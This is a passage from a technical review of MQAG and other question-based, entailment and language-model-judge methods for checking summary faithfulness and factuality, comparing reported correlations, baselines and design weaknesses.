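MQAG's highest correlations are based on very few systems. SummEval has 16, and the podcast correlation uses only the 15 abstractive systems. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval on SummEval is 0.85 to 0.98 for the RACE version and 0.59 to 0.94 for QuestEval. On podcasts, it is 0.61 to 0.95 for the RACE version and 0.33 to 0.90 for BERTScore. The differences could still be real even though the intervals overlap, because the methods scored the same summaries, but Manakul and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

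Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly split SummEval's systems and articles in half, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. The standard formula's 95% intervals contained it only 87% of the time. A better method gave an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level rank correlation of ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences. Running the automatic method on articles that nobody has rated can reduce the uncertainty, because it gives a better estimate of each system's average score. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports narrower intervals from doing this, though with MQAG it would take a lot of computation.

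The results also depend on the correlation coefficient. When Manakul and colleagues used ranks instead of raw scores, QAGS fell from 0.812 to 0.421 on SummEval and BERTScore rose from 0.645 to 0.835. One or two systems with extreme scores probably cause these changes. MQAG's RACE version stayed high at 0.920, but its SQuAD version fell to 0.773, below BERTScore and QuestEval.

Manakul and colleagues also compared their settings on the same ratings they used for the headline results, which tends to inflate the scores of the chosen settings. They report 32 combinations of question source, training data, distance and filter, and chose the filter's threshold based on its effect on these sets. The inflation is probably limited, because they used one distance and one threshold throughout instead of picking the best for each task. On SummEval, for example, KL divergence would have given them 0.961.

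A bigger problem is that MQAG's baselines include neither QAFactEval nor SummaC. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already tested the parts of a span-based method one by one and assembled the best combination. They also tested SummaC, which applies an entailment model sentence by sentence, and reported results on the same two QAG sets that MQAG uses.

| Method | Who ran it | QAG-CNNDM | QAG-XSum |
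|---|---|---|---|
| MQAG (SQuAD) | Manakul and colleagues | 0.519 | 0.407 |
| QAFactEval | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| SummaC, without extra training | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Entailment, sentence by sentence | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Entailment, whole texts | Manakul and colleagues | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| QuestEval | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| QuestEval | Manakul and colleagues | 0.250 | 0.173 |

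QAFactEval did better than MQAG on both sets. On XSum-Hallucination's faithfulness ratings it scored 0.29, slightly below MQAG, although Fabbri and colleagues used a somewhat smaller selection of those summaries. If we accept their figures, SummEval, which has 16 points, is the only faithfulness task on which MQAG still comes first.

Comparing figures across studies is risky. In the two QuestEval rows, the same method scored twice as high on QAG-CNNDM in one study as in the other. QAGS also did worse in Manakul and colleagues' test (0.437) than in Wang and colleagues' own (0.545, or 0.579 with 50 questions). Differences in software versions or text preparation could explain these gaps. The difference in entailment scores has a clearer explanation. Manakul and colleagues gave a BERT model the whole article and summary at once, while Fabbri and colleagues used a stronger model, compared each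 summary sentence with every source sentence, and kept the best match. MQAG's lead over entailment on the QAG sets is therefore largely a lead over a weak version of the entailment method.

Fabbri and colleagues' tests of individual parts are also relevant to MQAG's design. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries and the share of inconsistent ones that a method classifies correctly. Replacing token F1 with their best trained model for comparing answers raised balanced accuracy from 71.7% to 77.5%, so a span-based method can fix much of its wording problem without multiple-choice questions. Giving zero to any question that can't be answered from the source, which MQAG doesn't do, raised it from 72.1% to 77.5%.

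A high correlation also doesn't prove that a method detects errors. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features such as word overlap. They then looked at the summaries the classifier got wrong, where surface features are misleading. All six methods they tested did worse on these summaries, and QuestEval's performance dropped sharply. QuestEval's scores also didn't meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors in a summary. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test MQAG, so we don't know how much of its agreement with raters comes from surface features.

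### Can the questions show where the error is?

Manakul and colleagues call MQAG "highly interpretable" because a reader can look at the questions whose answers differ between the source and the summary. The Edinburgh robbery question is a good example, but a few such examples don't show that the questions usually point to the right words, and the evidence from span-based methods is discouraging.

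Kamoi and colleagues tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on summaries in which annotators had marked each unsupported word. They compared both methods with a simple rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that doesn't occur in the source. The rule was better at locating errors on all three datasets. On one set of XSum summaries, counting only phrases that both question-based methods had checked, the rule's F1 score was 0.64, against 0.45 for QuestEval and 0.49 for QAFactEval. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the scores were 0.27 for the rule, 0.06 for QuestEval and 0.13 for QAFactEval. On the third dataset, though, the question-based methods were better than the rule at judging whole summaries.

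The main cause was that questions about a true detail repeated a false detail from the summary, as in the matchbox-label example. In the XSum summaries that contained errors, about 99% of QAFactEval's questions included at least one unsupported word, as did 48% of QuestEval's, which are shorter. These repeated errors made the methods more likely to mark true phrases as false. QuestEval passed 56% of the true phrases in this set when the question contained no unsupported detail, but only 30.5% when it did.

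Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but may be too vague. One summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, but the source also reports rain elsewhere. A model asked "Where was there heavy rain?" can reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which makes "Cambridgeshire" look wrong. Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long forms. No length located errors better than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that requires knowing in advance which phrases are wrong.

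They didn't test MQAG, and not all of this applies to it. MQAG's questions and options can also inherit errors, but the effect on the score may differ. In the matchbox example, a span-based method marks the labels as false because it finds no answer in the source. MQAG's answering model has to choose an option, and will probably choose the labels whichever text it reads. MQAG would then correctly treat the labels as supported, but this question would not reveal that the 15 years are unsupported. Finding that error would take another question, and MQAG samples its questions without ensuring that they cover every detail.

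Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer entailment. They found that long questions, which repeat most of a summary sentence, give the best verdicts on whole summaries. They argue that checking such a question and its answer against the source is close to checking the sentence itself, which an entailment model does directly. The question-based method also has to compare answers, which can go wrong, and in their view it doesn't locate errors well enough to justify the extra step. An entailment method that checks each grammatical link between words separately scored 0.78 on the XSum set where QAFactEval scored 0.49. But it had the advantage of training on human-annotated XSum summaries, and on CNN/DailyMail it scored 0.20, below the simple rule's 0.27.

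The case for entailment is less clear when judging whole summaries. Fabbri and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on six datasets and got 77.8% for QAFactEval and 75.7% for the best pure entailment method. A combination of the two approaches, tuned on human-labelled examples, reached 79.5%. This suggests questions catch some errors that entailment misses.

Later researchers have tried smaller or more flexible units. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) checks one relation at a time, such as that between a verb and its subject, so an error in one detail is less likely to affect the check of another. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) argues that neither question-answer pairs nor spans can represent every kind of error, and has language models describe each error in free text instead.

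## Do generated questions help more than asking a model directly?

MQAG's developers ran an early comparison in 2023, when they created SelfCheckGPT, a method for finding invented facts in a language model's answers. One of its five versions uses MQAG's multiple-choice questions, and another asks a language model directly whether one text supports another. The direct version agreed much better with human judges, though it also used a much stronger model.

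### Checking an answer against other answers

Unlike a summary, a model's answer to an open question usually has no source to check it against, so Manakul and colleagues compare it with more of the model's own answers. They give the model the same request another 20 times, with settings that make its wording and content vary, and compare each sentence of the first answer with these samples. They assume that facts the model has learned will recur across the samples, while invented ones will vary. For example, a model will probably continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but many continuations of "John Smith is a" are about equally likely.

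This changes the target from faithfulness to factuality. When MQAG checks a summary, disagreement with the source is the fault, whereas in SelfCheckGPT, disagreement between samples is only a clue that something is false. If a model has learned the wrong birth date for someone and repeats it in all 20 samples, every sample supports the error and the method passes it. If the first answer includes a true but minor detail that most samples omit, the method may flag it as invented.

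### Counting matches

In the MQAG version, the generators write questions and options about one sentence of the first answer. The answering model then chooses an option using the first answer, and chooses again using each sample. Only its top choice counts, so this version drops MQAG's comparison of probabilities. This probably makes little difference, because in MQAG's own tests the top choice did about as well as the full probabilities when scores were averaged over many answers.

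A sample is a match if it leads to the same choice as the first answer, and otherwise a mismatch. The simplest score is the share of mismatches. Manakul and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the sentence is false. They assume that true and false sentences are equally common, that a sample matches a true sentence 80% of the time, and that it fails to match a false one 80% of the time. If the samples are independent, then with $N_m$ matches and $N_n$ mismatches, Bayes' theorem gives

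$$P(\text{false})=\frac{0.2^{N_m}\,0.8^{N_n}}{0.2^{N_m}\,0.8^{N_n}+0.8^{N_m}\,0.2^{N_n}}=\frac{4^{N_n}}{4^{N_m}+4^{N_n}}$$

With 12 matches and 8 mismatches, simple counting gives 0.4, while this formula gives 1/257, or about 0.004. The score depends only on the difference between the two counts, so it behaves almost like a majority vote. Ten matches and ten mismatches give 0.5, but eleven and nine give 0.06. These scores are too extreme because samples from one model share its mistakes and so aren't independent.

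A sample may also lack an answer to the question, so its match or mismatch is weighted by its answerability, the estimated probability that it contains an answer. The score of 0.004 assumes that all 20 samples contain an answer. If the 12 matching samples each had an answerability of 0.25 and the other 8 each had 0.9, the weighted counts would be 3 and 7.2, and the score would rise to 0.997.

Answerability improved the results. Simple counting had a correlation of 0.574 with human ratings, compared with 0.564 for the formula alone and 0.611 for the formula with answerability. Manakul and colleagues didn't report a test of simple counting with answerability, which might have worked just as well.

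### The test on biographies

For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, most of them people. Annotators labelled each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate (27%), partly wrong (33%) or entirely invented (40%), and a passage's human score was the average over its sentences. Manakul and colleagues also ran each version using the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article as a reference text instead of the samples. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the human scores.

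| Version | With 20 samples | With the reference text |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.582 | 0.587 |
| MQAG questions | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| Rare words | 0.647 | 0.287 |
| Entailment | 0.741 | 0.788 |
| Direct prompt | 0.783 | 0.859 |

For the direct prompt, ChatGPT read a sentence and a sample and answered whether the sample supported the sentence. The sentence's score was the share of "no" answers. The rare-words version only counts how often each word occurs in the samples and scores a sentence by its rarest word, yet it did better than the question-based method. Even GPT-3's word probabilities, which require no samples, reached 0.578.

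Using the reference text makes the task much more like checking a summary against its source. Entailment and the direct prompt both improved with this more reliable text, while the questions did slightly worse. The question-answering step may make poor use of a source, but there are other possible reasons. With samples, each question's score combines 20 answers, which removes some of the noise, while the reference gives only one. The reference is also only an opening paragraph, so it omits many details. When it doesn't answer a question, the answerability weighting moves the score towards a neutral 0.5, whereas ChatGPT should answer "no", which is usually right because 73% of the sentences in the collection contain errors.

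The direct prompt was much better than the generated questions at picking out accurate single sentences, both with and without the reference. Adding the reference raised the questions' score from 0.481 to 0.520 and the direct prompt's from 0.671 to 0.731, on a measure that combines precision and recall and on which guessing would score 0.270.

Part of this lead comes from the model. The questions relied on T5-large and Longformer, which are much smaller than ChatGPT. Direct prompting also needs a capable model, and Manakul and colleagues found that LLaMA and a smaller GPT-3 couldn't do the task. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the entailment version used DeBERTa-v3-large, which is about the same size as Longformer, and still beat the question method by 0.13. The question method needs a sensible question, plausible options and several correct readings, and a failure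 at any of these steps can spoil the result. An entailment model makes a single comparison, of the kind it was trained to make.

### Language models as judges

Direct prompting has since become common, and researchers call a model used this way a language-model judge. *RubriX* (2026) describes a fast judge and tests it on the same QAGS summaries as MQAG, with one question for each whole summary: "Is the summary factually supported by the article?"

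A judge may give different verdicts on the same summary. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on SummaC, a benchmark of six datasets that shares its name with the entailment method. The judges labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source. In the table, self-agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for identical verdicts, and the other columns give balanced accuracy against human labels.

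| Judge | Self-agreement | One run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority voting helped all three. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling, so that a judge gives the same output every time, hurts accuracy. But the losses are no larger than the normal variation between runs, so this conclusion seems too strong.

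Qwen3's 79.4% is only slightly better than the 77.8% that Fabbri and colleagues reported for QAFactEval on the same benchmark. However, Qwen3 had no special training for the task, and all three judges are open-weight models that are now well behind the best. The best current models may be more consistent and accurate judges.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on who the raters are. On SummEval's consistency ratings, Haldar and Hockenmaier's best judge agreed with experts at 0.726, not far below the 0.798 among the experts. Agreement between experts and crowd workers was much lower, at most 0.247 on any of the four qualities they rated. The QAGS ratings come from crowd workers, so a judge could match experts closely and still have a mediocre correlation with those ratings.

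Judges also disagree with each other. In the SelfCheckGPT experiments, GPT-3 and ChatGPT both judged 7,632 pairs of sentences and samples with the same prompt and gave the same verdict on 82% of them.

Like MQAG's answering model, a judge can rely on prior knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested judges on answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Half of the answers were correct copies of the reference text and half were wrong. Without the reference text, the judges gave the right label 55% to 75% of the time. A judge asked directly may therefore accept an addition that is true but missing from the source.

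Gales and colleagues have worked on some of these problems. In *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023), they had a language model choose the better of two texts instead of scoring each one. CrossCheckGPT (2024) compares a model's output with the outputs of other models, which can expose an error that one model always repeats but not an error that they all share. SkillAggregation (2024) combines the verdicts of several judges and estimates how reliable each judge is without human labels.

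### Checking one claim at a time

Judges can also split a text into claims and check each one, without writing questions. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, compared this with direct judging in experiments from 2025. They took 100 questions with known answers and had a language model produce five versions of each answer, from an accurate paraphrase to one full of errors. In an answer about US Independence Day, the first altered version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and the last also replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

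A good score should fall steadily as errors accumulate, so the ideal correlation with the version number is −1. The six direct judges had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, and the claim-based methods between −0.82 and −0.87. Llama 3.3 (70B) reached −0.74 as a direct judge, but −0.83 when it only split the answer into claims and an entailment model checked them.

The design of the test favours claim-based methods. Each version changes a further group of facts, so the share of correct claims falls with each version almost by definition. A judge that gives a very low score after one serious error would do badly on this test, even though many readers would agree with it. The Llama comparison also adds two things at once, the splitting and the entailment model. Still, a single overall verdict may well overlook small mistakes. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier test, FBI (2024), in which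 judges missed the drop in quality from deliberate errors more than half the time on average.

Zhang's test is better controlled because each judge uses both methods, with equally detailed instructions. On TruthfulQA, checking claims separately gave the right label for 96% to 98% of answers, compared with 93% to 97% for a single overall judgement. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. Both methods used similar amounts of text, so checking claims separately needn't take much more computation.

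On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, the overall judgement beat claim-by-claim checking by 7 to 16 percentage points. But Zhang's labels for ASQA count an answer as only partly supported if it leaves out some of the reference, even when everything in it is correct. A judge that lists the claims in an answer can't detect what is missing. Since omissions don't make a summary unfaithful, the TruthfulQA result is more relevant here. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by a looser standard, closer to factual correctness, claim-by-claim checking did better for all three judges tested, but only by one or two answers.

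Small specialised models are another alternative to large judges. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, MiniCheck, a checker with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at about 1/400 of the cost. They also cite Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that adding empty phrases like "the document discusses" can raise the scores such checkers give. This works less well on prompted large language models.

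### Questions written by language models

Some evidence still favours questions. TRUE (2022), cited by Gharsallah and colleagues, compared methods on 11 datasets. Large entailment models and question-based methods did best, and their strengths were complementary. Language models can also now write and answer questions far better than T5-large and Longformer could.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, which uses yes-or-no questions. A language model breaks the instructions for a rating task into specific requirements and turns these into questions. A question might be whether every name in the summary matches the source. A model then answers each question about each summary, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Unlike MQAG's questions, BinEval's can't repeat a summary's false details, because they come from the instructions. But this makes BinEval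 more like asking a judge several narrow questions than like giving a reading test.

NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* reports that BinEval had the best average rank correlation with human ratings on QAGS, but only narrowly beat G-Eval, a judge that reasons step by step and then gives a single score. BinEval used Claude and G-Eval used GPT-4, so the lead could come from the model. But NotesByLex also reports that BinEval beat G-Eval with a weaker model, gpt-oss. Other judges tend to give nearly everything a high score, while BinEval's scores are spread more like human ratings, which matters when setting a pass mark.

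*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to MQAG. A language model writes 4 to 10 questions with answers from the summary, then answers the same questions from the source. The model can reply that the source has no answer, which normally counts against the summary. Allowing this reply fixes one of MQAG's main weaknesses. But the answers are free text, so the method has to compare them without MQAG's fixed options.

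The results suggest that this comparison is still fragile. Nguyen and colleagues measure agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order as the human ratings minus the share ranked in the opposite order. On QAGS-XSum, their larger model scored 0.203 when it compared answers by exact or partial word matches, slightly above QuestEval's 0.182. The score dropped to 0.002 when they used word vectors to compare meanings instead. They used the same pass mark of 0.6 for every kind of comparison, which may not suit the vectors.

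On QAGS-CNNDM, the improvement over QuestEval was larger, with a best score of 0.311 against 0.173. But Nguyen and colleagues compared LongSumEval only with older question-based methods, not with MQAG or a direct judge. The improvement could therefore come entirely from using a better language model, and the same model might do as well or better if asked directly whether the source supports the summary.

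Writers can also use the questions to find what to fix. Nguyen and colleagues gave a language model the questions where summary and source disagreed, along with the source's answers, and had it revise the summary. Consistency scores rose by 28% to 47% for summaries that started with low ones. But LongSumEval produced both the feedback and the scores, so the gain may partly reflect fitting the summaries to its questions. Some of the gain is also probably regression to the mean, because summaries chosen for their low scores tend to score higher the second time anyway. When they revised all the summaries, the change in consistency ranged from a 6% fall to a 7% rise, depending on the dataset.
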